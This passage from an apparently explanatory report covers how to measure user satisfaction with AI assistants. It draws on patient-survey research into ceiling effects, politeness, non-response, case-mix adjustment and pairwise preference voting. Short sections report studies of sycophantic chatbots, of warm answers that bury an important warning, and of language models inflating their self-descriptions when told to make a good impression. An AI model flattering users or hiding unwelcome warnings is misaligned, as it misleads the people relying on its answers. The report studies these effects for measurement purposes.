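The scores had a reliability of 0.71, which Caronni and colleagues interpret as enough to distinguish about two levels of satisfaction, high and low. Fifteen of the 111 participants gave the top answer to every question they answered. The paper reports this as about 16%, but 15 out of 111 is 13.5%, so the questionnaire would fall below the 15% threshold, as the Danish one did. Without those 15 people, the reliability rises to 0.81. *Validation of an instrument for measuring satisfaction of patients undergoing hemodialysis* found much the same mismatch, with patients' satisfaction about two logits above the level of the questions.

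Both studies recommend writing harder questions. Caronni and colleagues suggest asking about a device's appearance, or whether a wheelchair makes its user feel comfortable among strangers. For an assistant, an easy item might be "The answer was relevant", and a harder one "I used the answer without changing anything". A developer would have to measure which items are hard, since intuition is a poor guide. The developer would also have to check that a hard item still measures the same thing as the others, because many people may dislike the look of a wheelchair that works well for them.

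The analysis also showed, as no top-box share would, that people were more easily satisfied with some kinds of device than with others. Communication aids came out at −1.18 logits and prostheses at 1.26, so the same total score reflects a more satisfied user when it comes from someone with a prosthesis. On the item about how easily the device adjusts, patients tended to give lower ratings than caregivers who were equally satisfied overall, probably because some patients have trouble using their hands.

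Ratings of assistants very likely have the same problem. Users may be easier to please with a birthday poem than with a bug fix, so a product used mostly by programmers could score below one used mostly for poems, even if it is no worse. Item response models can correct for this if enough people rate both kinds of task. In the Milan study, most participants had filled in questionnaires for two or more devices, which allows the model to separate the device's effect on ratings from how strictly each user rates.

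Users won't answer eight questions after every chat, but the model doesn't require them to. Once a developer knows how hard each item is, it can show each user one item chosen at random from a large set and still place two versions of the assistant on a common scale. A single answer gives only a rough idea of how satisfied one user is, but that matters little when comparing averages. The preparation is difficult because the developer has to write hard items and then estimate their difficulty from several hundred people willing to answer more than one.

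## Politeness, social desirability and who chooses to answer

A longer scale or a harder question helps only if people answer frankly and unhappy people answer at all. High ratings have at least six possible explanations, and several can be true at once. Each makes a different prediction, so a developer can distinguish some of them by varying one condition and checking whether the ratings change.

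| Explanation | What it would mean for an assistant | Data that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Real satisfaction | The answers were good | Ratings fall when randomly chosen users get a worse version |
| Low expectations | Users had hoped for little | Ratings depend on what users expected before they started |
| Gratitude | Users are thankful for quick, free help | The same users give lower ratings some weeks later |
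| Deference | Users assume that the assistant knows better | Novices rate an answer higher than people who know the subject |
| Social desirability | Users want to seem kind or reasonable | Ratings depend on who asks, or on whether replies are anonymous |
| Selective response | Dissatisfied users don't leave ratings | The average falls as more of the invited users reply |

Some of these tests don't separate politeness from other influences on ratings. Kortlever, Haidar and colleagues suggest that patients may give top ratings out of politeness or gratitude soon after a visit and feel differently a few weeks later. But by then they also know whether the treatment worked, as the founder of the lunch-delivery business would know whether her cash had run out. A lower rating could reflect either fading gratitude or new information. Comparing novices with experts has a similar problem, because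 novices may get more out of the answer.

Expectations are harder to study with an assistant than with a hospital, because they can change the assistant's replies as well as how users rate them. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* describes a study in which the same chatbot responded differently depending on what its users assumed about AI. Someone who expects little may therefore write in a way that gets a worse reply, and her low rating would be accurate.

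### Correcting scores for social desirability

One way to deal with polite answers is to measure how prone each person is to give them, and correct the ratings. Badejo, Ramtin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Adjusting for Social Desirability Reduce Ceiling Effects and Increase Variation*, tried this with 118 adults seeing specialists about muscle, bone or joint problems. The patients rated their satisfaction on an iterative scale, the ladder of statements described earlier, and on an ordinal scale from 0 to 10. They also filled in a 13-item version of the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which contains statements that sound creditable but are rarely true. People who claim many of these for themselves get a high social desirability score, on a range from 0 to 13.

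The researchers then weighted each patient's satisfaction by the desirability score. Before weighting, 56 patients (47%) had the top score on the ladder and 95 (81%) had it on the 0-to-10 scale. After weighting, three patients (2.5%) had the top score on each.

The result doesn't show that politeness explains nearly all of the ceiling, because weighting by a second score breaks up ties regardless of what that score measures. If 95 patients all gave a 10 and a researcher weighted their ratings by shoe size, the identical scores would spread out, and only the patients with shoe sizes at one extreme would stay at the top. Something similar may have happened in the study. The two scales started with very different ceilings and ended with exactly the same number of patients at the top, which is what we'd expect if that number depended mostly on how many patients had an extreme desirability score.

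A simple check would be to shuffle the desirability scores randomly among the patients and repeat the weighting. If the ceiling falls just as far, the original fall is not evidence of politeness. The correlation between desirability and satisfaction is more useful than the size of the fall. If it were 0.3, for example, desirability would account for 9% of the variation in satisfaction (the square of 0.3), provided the scale does measure social desirability.

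*Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2022) describes a growing body of research proposing that social desirability scales measure real traits rather than a bias in answering. Their paper *Why it is impossible to give the right response* (2022) uses the example statement "I never lie". Recruiters treat agreement with it as a lie because hardly anyone could truthfully agree, so an unusually honest applicant gets the same mark as a boastful one. *Substantive individual differences in social desirability* (Perinelli, 2026), which followed 2,648 people over six yearly surveys, describes the dispute as still open.

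If people with high desirability scores really are more agreeable, they may get on better with their doctors and have better visits, and the weighting would then remove real satisfaction. So we can't tell from the study how much of the ceiling comes from social desirability. In a small experiment within the study, average satisfaction did not differ between patients who completed the desirability scale before the satisfaction questions and those who completed it afterwards, so there is no sign that the scale itself changed how people rated their care.

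For a developer, changing the conditions under which users give ratings works better than trying to correct for personality. The developer can randomly assign users to rate the same assistant either anonymously or by name, which gives both groups about the same mix of personalities. If similar shares of each group reply and their ratings differ, the promise of anonymity caused the difference.

### Patients who don't want to be a nuisance

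Interviews give a better idea of why patients might be generous. For *Wasting the doctor's time?* (Llanwarne, Newbould and colleagues, 2017), researchers filmed consultations at 12 English general practices in the bottom quarter nationally for patients' ratings of communication. Patients filled in a short questionnaire about the doctor's communication straight afterwards, and within four weeks an interviewer watched the recording with 52 of them and discussed it. Even in these low-scoring practices, the patients had rated 94.5% of the items "good" or "very good".

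The interviewers had not planned to ask about wasting the doctor's time, but patients kept raising it, often when they discussed whether the doctor had given them enough time or taken their problem seriously. Many insisted that, unlike other people, they only went when they really needed to. One young mother said, "There's a weird thing in the NHS where you're grateful for the service," and added that this made her feel responsible if she wasted it. Others described doctors who seemed to want them out of the room.

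A patient who isn't sure she deserved an appointment may hesitate to complain that it was short. But Llanwarne and colleagues don't report whether patients with this worry gave higher scores, and some of the complaints concerned earlier visits rather than the recorded one. The interviews make it plausible that gratitude and deference raise ratings, but they don't show by how much.

Farrington, Burt and colleagues (2016), in *Doctors’ engagements with patient experience surveys in primary and secondary care*, interviewed 41 English doctors who had recently received feedback from their own patients. One doctor often heard patients apologise for taking up time, and thought this politeness might lead to positive feedback. But the doctors also suspected bias in the opposite direction, from patients with a grudge, patients whose bad experience with the receptionist affected their view of the consultation,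 and patients who gave a low score because the doctor had rightly refused them antibiotics. Doctors have an interest in doubting ratings of their own work, so this is weak evidence about the patients, but high scores don't rule out negative biases.

Much of the patients' worry has no counterpart with an AI assistant, because a user who asks a trivial question doesn't take anyone else's appointment. Deference may transfer better, since people often ask about things they can't judge for themselves. Users may also feel the awkwardness of criticising someone to their face. In a survey at a health centre in Kuwait, the treating doctors handed out the questionnaires right after the consultation, and *Patient satisfaction with the implementation of the family medicine model* lists social desirability as a material concern for that reason. An assistant that ends its answer with "Did that help?" raises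 much the same concern if people feel any need to be polite to it.

### Are people polite to computers?

Reeves and Nass (1996) explain the idea with a telephone call. If one of them rang a reader to ask how she liked their book, she would probably say it was fine, but she might be less positive if somebody else asked. They claim that people follow the same rule with computers.

*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports the main experiments. Thirty participants did a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical computer, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more positively than either of the other groups did. A second study, also with 30 people, found the same with computers that used a voice.

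The use of a second, identical computer makes the design convincing. If people were simply kinder when they typed than when they wrote by hand, they would have been just as kind on that machine. The same-computer group's evaluations were also more alike. Politeness can both raise the average rating and narrow the spread, which looks just like a ceiling effect in the data.

The samples were tiny, though. Splitting 30 people into three groups leaves about ten in each, and comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. A significant result from a study this small probably overstates the effect. The second study makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't show whether politeness adds a tenth of a point or a whole point to a five-point rating.

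Later work has challenged the idea that people treat computers as people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants did more to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than they did with a computer interviewer. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, argue from a laboratory experiment that people behave differently with computers than with people. *It's only a computer* (2014) proposes that people worry less about the impression they make when the interviewer is a virtual human.

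These findings contradict the politeness experiments less directly than they seem to. Nass and colleagues compared two computers, while Aharoni and Fridlund compared a computer with an apparent human. People could be slightly polite to a computer that asks about itself and much more polite to a person. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) challenges the experiments more directly. CASA stands for "Computers Are Social Actors", the theory behind the 1999 experiments, and the title suggests that users' social response to desktop computers has faded. Even if it has, users may still respond socially to an assistant that speaks in the first person and apologises for its mistakes.

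A trade article in Quirk's reports that identical survey questions drew kinder answers the more human presence there was, and that people on their own computers were the most candid. But computers don't seem to make people more candid than paper does. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, a meta-analysis, found a difference of only 0.01 between the two, which is practically nothing. It is still unclear whether people respond to an assistant that asks for its own rating more as they would to a form or to a person in the room.

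#### Evidence from language models

Published experiments that vary who asks users to rate a modern assistant are hard to find. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* instead varies what the user says, to test the related idea that people rate a chatbot's answer more highly after thanking it. Its interface offers some users a ready-made thank-you message, while others get a plain acknowledgement or no suggestion.

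Most people are not polite when they talk to AI assistants. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations. The tone was blunt in 81.5% of them, meaning that users gave terse commands without softening them or acknowledging the assistant's work. Only 5.6% were polite and 0.4% deferential. Politeness may also decline during a session, as it did in an experiment with 1,684 people cited in *No Universal Courtesy* (2026).

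This makes strong politeness in ratings less likely but doesn't test for it directly. A person who types curt requests like "fix this" may still hesitate to click thumbs-down. The people who leave ratings may also be more courteous than those who don't.

Users may be more polite to an assistant when they speak to it. *No Universal Courtesy* also cites a 25-person experiment in which people who talked to ChatGPT aloud used more polite language, and thought it more conscious, than people who typed. In a paper for survey researchers, Tourangeau (2001) notes that small cues may be enough to prompt social responses, and cites work by Nass, Moon and Green concluding that a computer's voice can trigger gender stereotypes. If users also give higher ratings out of politeness when they speak, a company that compares ratings of its voice and text versions will overrate the voice version.

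Developers sometimes use language models to simulate users, which is cheap but useless for studying users' politeness. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that simulated users were polite in 99.84% of cases, while real people were mostly neutral.

A company could easily run the missing experiment by showing every user the same rating panel at the same moment and randomly varying one line of text. Some users would see "How did I do?" from the assistant, and others would see "How did the assistant do?" from an independent research team. By the usual sample-size formula, about 390 ratings per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

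A constant amount of politeness would cancel out in an A/B test, so the bigger concern is whether politeness raises ratings more for a friendlier version. Testing that takes four groups, with each version paired with each wording. Detecting a politeness effect that is 0.2 standard deviations larger for the friendlier version would take about 780 ratings in each group.

### Paid annotators have a different audience

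Companies also pay annotators to score or compare answers. A user may want to be nice to the assistant, but an annotator has reason to look careful and decent to a company that can check her work and stop giving her tasks. She might point out small faults to show that she read closely, favour the longer answer because it seems more thorough, or mark down a crude joke that made her laugh. Social desirability could then lower some ratings instead of raising them, and the top-box share would not reveal this.

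This is an inference from the annotator's situation. The experiments with patients and computers described above didn't involve annotators, so they don't directly show whether the effect exists or how large it might be. A company could test for it by telling a random half of its annotators that a batch is anonymous and won't count towards their quality scores. If that half chooses different answers from the rest, some of the labels reflect what annotators think the company wants to see. Asking annotators to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one prevents them from being kind to both, but they can still pick the one that makes them look responsible.

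Outside raters can be poor substitutes for users. *Online vs Offline* (2024) found that, for chatbots designed to be empathetic, ratings by people who only read a conversation did not match the experience of those who had taken part. The outside raters also agreed little with each other. The mismatch between raters and users could arise without social desirability bias, because it is hard to tell from a transcript whether somebody felt understood. So a developer can't tell whether users are being polite just by checking whether annotators give lower scores.

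### Most users never answer

Even frank ratings can mislead if the users who give them differ from those who don't. Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, report early feedback on an assistant that Adobe built for business customers. Users rated 10.7% of interactions positively and 13.1% negatively, and left the remaining 76.2% unrated. That is far more feedback than the Asta research tools got. Still, the share of interactions that went well could be anywhere from 10.7%, if users were unhappy with every unrated interaction, to 86.9%, if they were happy with all of them. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the users who gave no rating.

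The ratings also came from a small part of the customer base. Two of the ten organisations gave no feedback, and among the other eight, the positive share of ratings ranged from 11% to 68%. One user gave about 30% of the feedback. If each person's clicks mostly express one general opinion, such a sample is at most as informative as one from about 11 equally active people ($1/0.3^2$), however many clicks it contains. A developer can reduce the influence of heavy users by averaging each user's ratings first and then averaging across users.

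Unlike most feedback, these ratings were more often negative than positive. Yet Maharaj and colleagues also mention "enthusiastic early customer feedback", and say that although an early version was wrong more than half the time, users in surveys and regular feedback sessions didn't seem to notice how often it was wrong. Perhaps customers were kinder when talking to Adobe's staff than when clicking a rating button. But the people in the meetings may have been different from those who clicked, or may not have recognised the errors, so this is only weak evidence of politeness.

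A small difference in reply rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users can greatly change measured satisfaction. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant and 7,000 of them are satisfied. If 4% of the satisfied users and 2% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the developer gets 280 positive ratings and 60 negative ones, which gives 82% satisfaction instead of 70%. If the reply rates are reversed, the developer gets 140 positive ratings and 120 negative ones, which gives 54%.

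An A/B test doesn't necessarily correct for differences in who replies. Users are assigned at random, but the new version can affect which of them reply, so the respondents in the two groups may not be comparable. Suppose the new version satisfies as many people as the old one, but is so irritating when it fails that dissatisfied users close the window, and their reply rate drops from 2% to 1%. If satisfied users reply at the same rate as before, the share of positive ratings rises from 82% to 90%. Counting complaints doesn't help either, since they fall by half.

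A developer can test how much selective response matters by varying how hard it tries to get an answer. It could randomly assign users to three groups, showing the first only the usual rating buttons, the second a direct request, and the third an offer of a small payment. If the reply rate rises across the groups from 3% to 20% to 60% while the share of positive ratings falls from 82% to 75% to 71%, the people who normally stay silent are less satisfied than those who click. The payment itself might make people grateful, which would hide part of the fall. The developer also needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the rating panel, because a new panel may attract different people.

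### Adjusting for who answered

Patient surveys have a standard correction, called *case-mix adjustment*, for differences between groups of respondents. It matters most when a survey compares services. AHRQ (2020), the US agency behind the CAHPS patient surveys, advises that reports for health providers include comparisons such as local or state averages. A clinic can fall below such an average just because its patients rate more harshly. Some doctors working in poor areas made this complaint about their own scores when Farrington and colleagues interviewed them.

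Suppose older patients rate every clinic one point higher than younger patients do:

| | Younger patients' average | Older patients' average | Share of younger patients | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8.2 | 9.2 | 80% | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Clinic B | 8.0 | 9.0 | 30% | 8.7 | 8.5 |

Clinic B has the higher raw average, even though both age groups prefer Clinic A. The adjustment asks what each clinic would score if it had the same mix of patients, in this case half younger and half older:

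$$\text{adjusted average} = \sum_g w_g\,\bar{y}_g$$

Here $\bar{y}_g$ is the clinic's average rating from group $g$, and $w_g$ is that group's share of the standard mix. For Clinic A this gives $0.5 \times 8.2 + 0.5 \times 9.2 = 8.7$. With more characteristics, such as age, education and health, the groups soon become too small to average. Researchers therefore use a regression to estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers ratings within the same clinic, and subtract those effects.

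A developer can use the same formula to correct for uneven response rates. If new users make up half of all users but only a tenth of those who leave ratings, the developer can give their ratings half of the total weight. This works only if the new users who leave ratings resemble those who don't.

Adjusting ratings for group differences assumes that groups rate differently because they have different standards, not because they get different service. If every assistant gives worse answers in Hindi than in English, low ratings from Hindi speakers are accurate, and adjusting for language would hide the poor service they get. Publishing each language's unadjusted average next to the adjusted total keeps the difference visible.

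Comparing products from different companies is harder still, because users choose their own assistant. Patients also choose their clinic, but often from the few near their home. Suppose two equally good assistants each have programmers as half of their users. One assistant's programmers are professionals with difficult problems, who rate it 3.5 on average, while the other's are students, who rate it 4.2. Everyone else rates the two the same. Adjusting for occupation changes nothing, because both products have the same share of programmers, and the assistant with the students still scores 0.35 points higher.

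Also adjusting for request difficulty would help in the example, but adjusting for how often people use the assistant could make the results worse. People use a good assistant more, so the correction would remove part of the difference the survey is meant to measure. Weighting cannot account for people who disliked a product and left, unless the researchers track them down.

The surest remedy for self-selection is to assign each participant an assistant at random and give everyone the same tasks. Then the researchers don't need to guess why people chose one product over another. They do have to persuade participants to keep using an assistant they wouldn't have picked, and count those who give up. Such a study measures how well each assistant serves people in general, rather than the people who choose it.

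## Asking which of two answers is better

An alternative to ratings is to show a person two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Rewording a rating request or adjusting for who replied still leaves users rating one answer at a time. A comparison has no top score, so someone who would have given both answers a 5 can still say which one she prefers.

But comparisons don't show the developer whether either answer was good enough. A new version can win 80% of its comparisons with the old one and still be unfit for use if the old one was terrible. Some forms let people reject both answers. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a request to two anonymous models and vote on the answers, has a "both bad" option. But researchers often discard these judgments. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes "both bad" votes before ranking the models. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*,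 a public dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed every pair if even one annotator said that neither answer was valid.

This is sensible for a ranking, because such votes don't favour either model. But they are the only votes that show whether people could use the answers at all, so their share is worth publishing next to the ranking. A developer could also ask after each choice whether the winning answer was good enough to use, though that is another thumbs rating, and people may answer it just as politely.

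### How many votes a small difference takes

In the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, people choose the better answer 88% of the time when its score is higher by 2. If it is higher by only 0.2, its share of the votes is $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or 55%, which is hard to tell from a coin toss. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard formula for the number of votes needed, leaving out ties:

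$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the winner's share and 50%. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, the numerator is $(1.96+0.84)^2 = 7.84$.

| Score gap | Share of votes for the better answer | Votes needed (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 14 |
| 1 | 73% | 37 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 131 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 790 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 3,100 |

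Lee prefers 90% power, which raises the figure for a 55% preference to 1,051.

Asking which of two answers is better saves little work over collecting ratings unless the ceiling is severe. In the earlier example, a new version improves users' experience by 0.3 standard deviations. If the experience of each answer varies independently, a user likes the new version's answer better 58% of the time, and about 280 comparisons are enough to show it, which means reading 560 answers. Ratings without a ceiling would take 348 in total, those with 65% of users at the top would take 608, and those with 95% at the top would take 1,960. Fewer comparisons could be enough, because one person judges both answers to the same request and differences in mood and task cancel out, but more could be needed if people can't see the difference between the answers.

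Close contests aren't rare. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, and in six the winner got 60% of the votes or less. The typical pair was much more lopsided, with a split of 82 to 18, but Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. A developer comparing this month's version with last month's can expect more near-ties than a website that matches all kinds of models.

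Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 votes first and using the result to work out how many more are needed. Relying on this method for close pairs would be unwise.

In Lee's example, one model gets 28 of 50 early votes (56%), which implies that about 730 votes are needed. But with only 50 votes, the true share could be from about 42% to 70%, so the number of votes needed could be 66 or many thousands. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest difference worth detecting and calculate the number of votes from that.

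### Ties, and what replaces them

When both answers are good, many people see no difference. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 160,000 votes from three arena datasets and found that 30–40% were draws. If 35% of votes are draws, a developer needs about 1,200 votes to get 790 decisive ones.

Draws between language models seem to depend more on the request than on how close the models are in strength, although rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that the two are equally strong. Draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings than between models with very different ones. A language model graded 3,000 requests from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in updating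 the models' ratings, predictions of later votes improved slightly, by 0.5–3% depending on the rating system.

A draw often means that the request left little room for a better answer, as when a user asks how many grams are in a cup of flour. Using harder requests can fix this, but changing the response format cannot. The evidence is modest, because a model judged how difficult the requests were and only the easiest of the six levels stood out from the rest.

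Forbidding ties doesn't remove the problem either. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, made annotators choose a side so that they would look harder at small differences. Three to five people judged each pair, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". In 22% of the pairs, the verdicts averaged roughly zero because annotators chose opposite sides. Agreement between annotators was 0.49 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers dropped outlying verdicts, contested pairs and pairs that averaged zero. This filtering may be right for training data, but the discarded pairs include the close ones, which matter most to a developer comparing two good versions.

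Both NVIDIA datasets publish how strong the preferences were, which few preference datasets record:

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of requests | Annotation company | Where verdicts cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | No overall preference |
| HelpSteer3, general | 18,638 | WildChat | Scale AI | "Better", on either side |
| HelpSteer3, science and engineering | 4,918 | WildChat | Scale AI | "Better", on either side |
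| HelpSteer3, code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | "Better", on either side |
| HelpSteer3, languages other than English | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Translated | No overall preference |

ShareGPT and WildChat are public collections of people's chats with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the difference in HelpSteer3. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, or the multilingual requests may have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality. Neither explanation fits the whole table, because Scale AI also annotated the older dataset, where verdicts cluster around zero, and the coding requests also came from ShareGPT. Until someone separates the effect of annotator training from that of the requests, it is safer to compare the strength of preferences only within one annotation project.

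Strength of preference is still worth recording. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used HelpSteer3 to check how often one annotator agreed with the others when the others all favoured the same answer. The stronger their preference, the more often the remaining annotator agreed (a correlation of 0.30). Slight preferences are therefore noisier, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Careful readers also disagree. For *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two of the researchers each judged which of two answers a described student would prefer, and they agreed on 142 of 204 pairs (70%, compared with 50% expected by chance).

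### Do ratings and choices agree?

The HelpSteer2 annotators first rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5 and then chose between the two. Their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in ratings, but this probably overstates the agreement, because people who have just rated one answer higher will want to choose it. When two answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, which is the best evidence here that a comparison picks up differences that a five-point scale misses.

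An older study seems to have found the opposite. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and choices independently for 500 pairs of answers and found that the two matched in only 40.6%. Most mismatches involved ties, with one method giving a tie and the other a winner in 45% of the pairs. In another 14.2%, the higher-rated answer lost the comparison. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one in about two-thirds of cases.

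Ratings and choices still disagreed a lot, but much of the mismatch may be ordinary noise. The answers in each pair came from the same small model and were often close. Annotators also gave many of them a perfect 7, which creates ties in the ratings. Even when people all made choices, agreement between them was only 62.7%, with half credit for ties.

Seeing two answers together can change what people pay attention to. In one pair from the study, one answer was dense and the other was dull. Annotators who chose between them preferred the dense one, while those who rated it marked it down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

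Experts' judgements of paintings show a pattern similar to HelpSteer2's. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts agreed with each other more when choosing between paintings than when rating them, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality judged. This doesn't prove that the choices are more accurate, since the experts could share a bias.

### What tips a close choice

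If two answers are nearly equal in substance, small differences in presentation can decide the vote. The largest recent study of this comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models by adding presentation to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f)}}$$

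Here $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers on a feature $f$, such as length or the amount of bold text, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. With all the features included, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, and an answer one standard deviation longer had 8% higher odds. Varied vocabulary had the strongest reliable association, at 17%, which may partly reflect more specific answers.

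Raising the odds by 11% turns an even contest into a 52.6% to 47.4% split. That equals about 0.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, half of the 0.2 gap that takes 790 votes to detect. If the association is causal, two standard deviations more bold text could offset an answer's small disadvantage in substance. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

The ranking adjusted for formatting isn't necessarily better than the raw one. Good models may format their answers clearly because that helps readers, in which case the adjustment removes real quality. The researchers checked both rankings against tests of ability that don't depend on votes. The adjusted ranking did no better, and possibly slightly worse, but none of the differences was statistically clear. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and say that only an experiment that varies presentation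 while keeping content fixed can settle the question.

Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. It was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after several. People who continue a conversation may read more carefully or ask different questions.

Studies disagree on whether longer answers win. Bansal and colleagues found no difference in length between winning and losing answers, but they had capped the answers at a short length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that winning answers were longer and that preference was associated with worse scores on safety-critical criteria. Earlier, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores give little weight to factual errors.

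The evidence on confidence comes from language models acting as judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that assertive or wordy answers swayed these models more when they chose between two answers than when they scored each one separately, especially if the answers were close in quality. People may differ, but the same effect is plausible in them, because someone choosing between two equally good answers has to find some reason to prefer one, and tone is easy to notice.

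Friendliness doesn't always help. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people rated a friendly chatbot and a direct one about equally for helpfulness (6.16 and 5.98) and naturalness (5.12 and 4.92). But each person used only one of the chatbots, so nobody could compare them directly.

A developer could test whether users prefer an assistant that agrees with them by borrowing a design from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Participants talked to either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, without knowing which, and then chose the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. For a randomly selected 1% of them, the choice counted. That chance gives people a reason to think about what they want next, which a vote on a finished answer does not.

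Language models that judge answers also favour whichever one they see first. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) put this advantage at 8.6 percentage points, more than the median improvement of 7.0 points claimed in 53 published comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders cancels out the advantage. Compar:IA's human voters showed no such effect, and the first answer won 49.9% of the time.

### Options that look equally good

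Psychologists have long had a similar problem with personality tests. A job applicant can agree strongly with both "I finish what I start" and "I get on well with people". In a *forced-choice* test, she must choose which describes her better. If the statements are paired so that both look equally good, which is called desirability matching, she can't improve her image by choosing one over the other, so her choice is more likely to reflect what she is like.

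Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested the idea on language models rather than people. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 invented characters with known personalities. They rated 60 statements individually and also chose between the same statements arranged in 30 pairs, matched to within 0.18 points on a desirability scale from 1 to 9. The models completed each version twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

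The second instruction made the characters look significantly better in all 45 combinations of model and personality trait with ratings, but in only four with matched pairs. The matched pairs were somewhat worse at recovering the characters' assigned personalities, but they also produced half as many answers.

The study has no version with unmatched pairs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the matching and how much from having to choose. Okada and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues (2023), and two earlier ones, as evidence that people fake less on forced-choice tests than on rating scales. They caution that the human studies used many different tests and didn't always control for desirability.

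Ordinary preference labels come from forced choices between two answers that haven't been matched for warmth, so people can still choose the more flattering one.

### Could answers be matched on tone?

Suppose a warm tone adds 0.5 to an answer's score and a prominent warning about cash adds 0.3. If the founder of the lunch-delivery business compares a warm answer that buries the warning with a plain one that opens with it, the warm answer leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of the time. Matching the answers on tone reverses the result, and the one that opens with the warning leads by 0.3 and wins 57% of the time.

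The simplest way to match answers is to have a language model rewrite both in the same tone, length and format. The developer would then ask one group of people to rate only the tone, discard the pairs whose tone still differs, and show the rest to a second group. The main risk is that rewriting changes the content, for example by softening "you will run out of cash" into "cash flow may need attention". Someone has to check that each claim and warning is still there. This check is manageable for a few hundred pairs but not for all of a developer's preference labels.

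Another way is to generate many answers with each version and keep the pairs that happen to match, much as Okada and colleagues selected their statements from a larger pool. This requires no rewriting, but if one version is nearly always warmer, the matching answers will be unusual for at least one version.

Some tone can't be separated from content, because bad news is less pleasant than praise however kindly the assistant puts it. If raters judge the honest answer to be colder just because it contains the warning, strict matching on tone would discard the pairs that matter most. Raters should judge the manner of an answer, such as its greetings, compliments and reassurance, rather than how it makes them feel.

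A small experiment would show whether answers need to be matched on tone before they are compared. The developer writes four answers to each request, with the warning either first or buried and the tone either warm or plain. Comparing answers that differ only in tone measures how much tone affects people's choices, and takes about 130 votes if the gap is 0.5. Comparing answers that differ only in the warning's position takes about 350 votes if the gap is 0.3. If tone matters little, the developer can keep using ordinary pairs. If it matters a lot, matched pairs better show which content people prefer, while unmatched pairs still show which version they would choose as a whole.

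## Asking users what happened

Ratings and side-by-side choices record users' overall judgments. A developer who knows that 82% of users were satisfied, or that 55% preferred the new version, still doesn't know whether the assistant skipped a question or made a warning easy to miss. In an experience report, users say whether particular things like these happened. Hospitals have collected such reports since the 1980s, and most of what they learned about wording the questions applies to assistants too.

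### From satisfaction to events

Two families of patient surveys led the change. The Picker Institute, a research organisation, developed a questionnaire that US hospitals have used since 1987 and European ones since 1998, according to *Measuring Patient Experience and Patient Satisfaction*. AHRQ launched the other family, CAHPS (Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems), in 1995. AHRQ's *The CAHPS Program* explains that satisfaction surveys at the time differed between sponsors, often changed from year to year, and gave no usable information about what had happened to patients. Coulter's *Trends in patients’ experience of the NHS* (2005) reports that in 1997 the British government announced that every NHS facility would have to survey a sample of its patients regularly.

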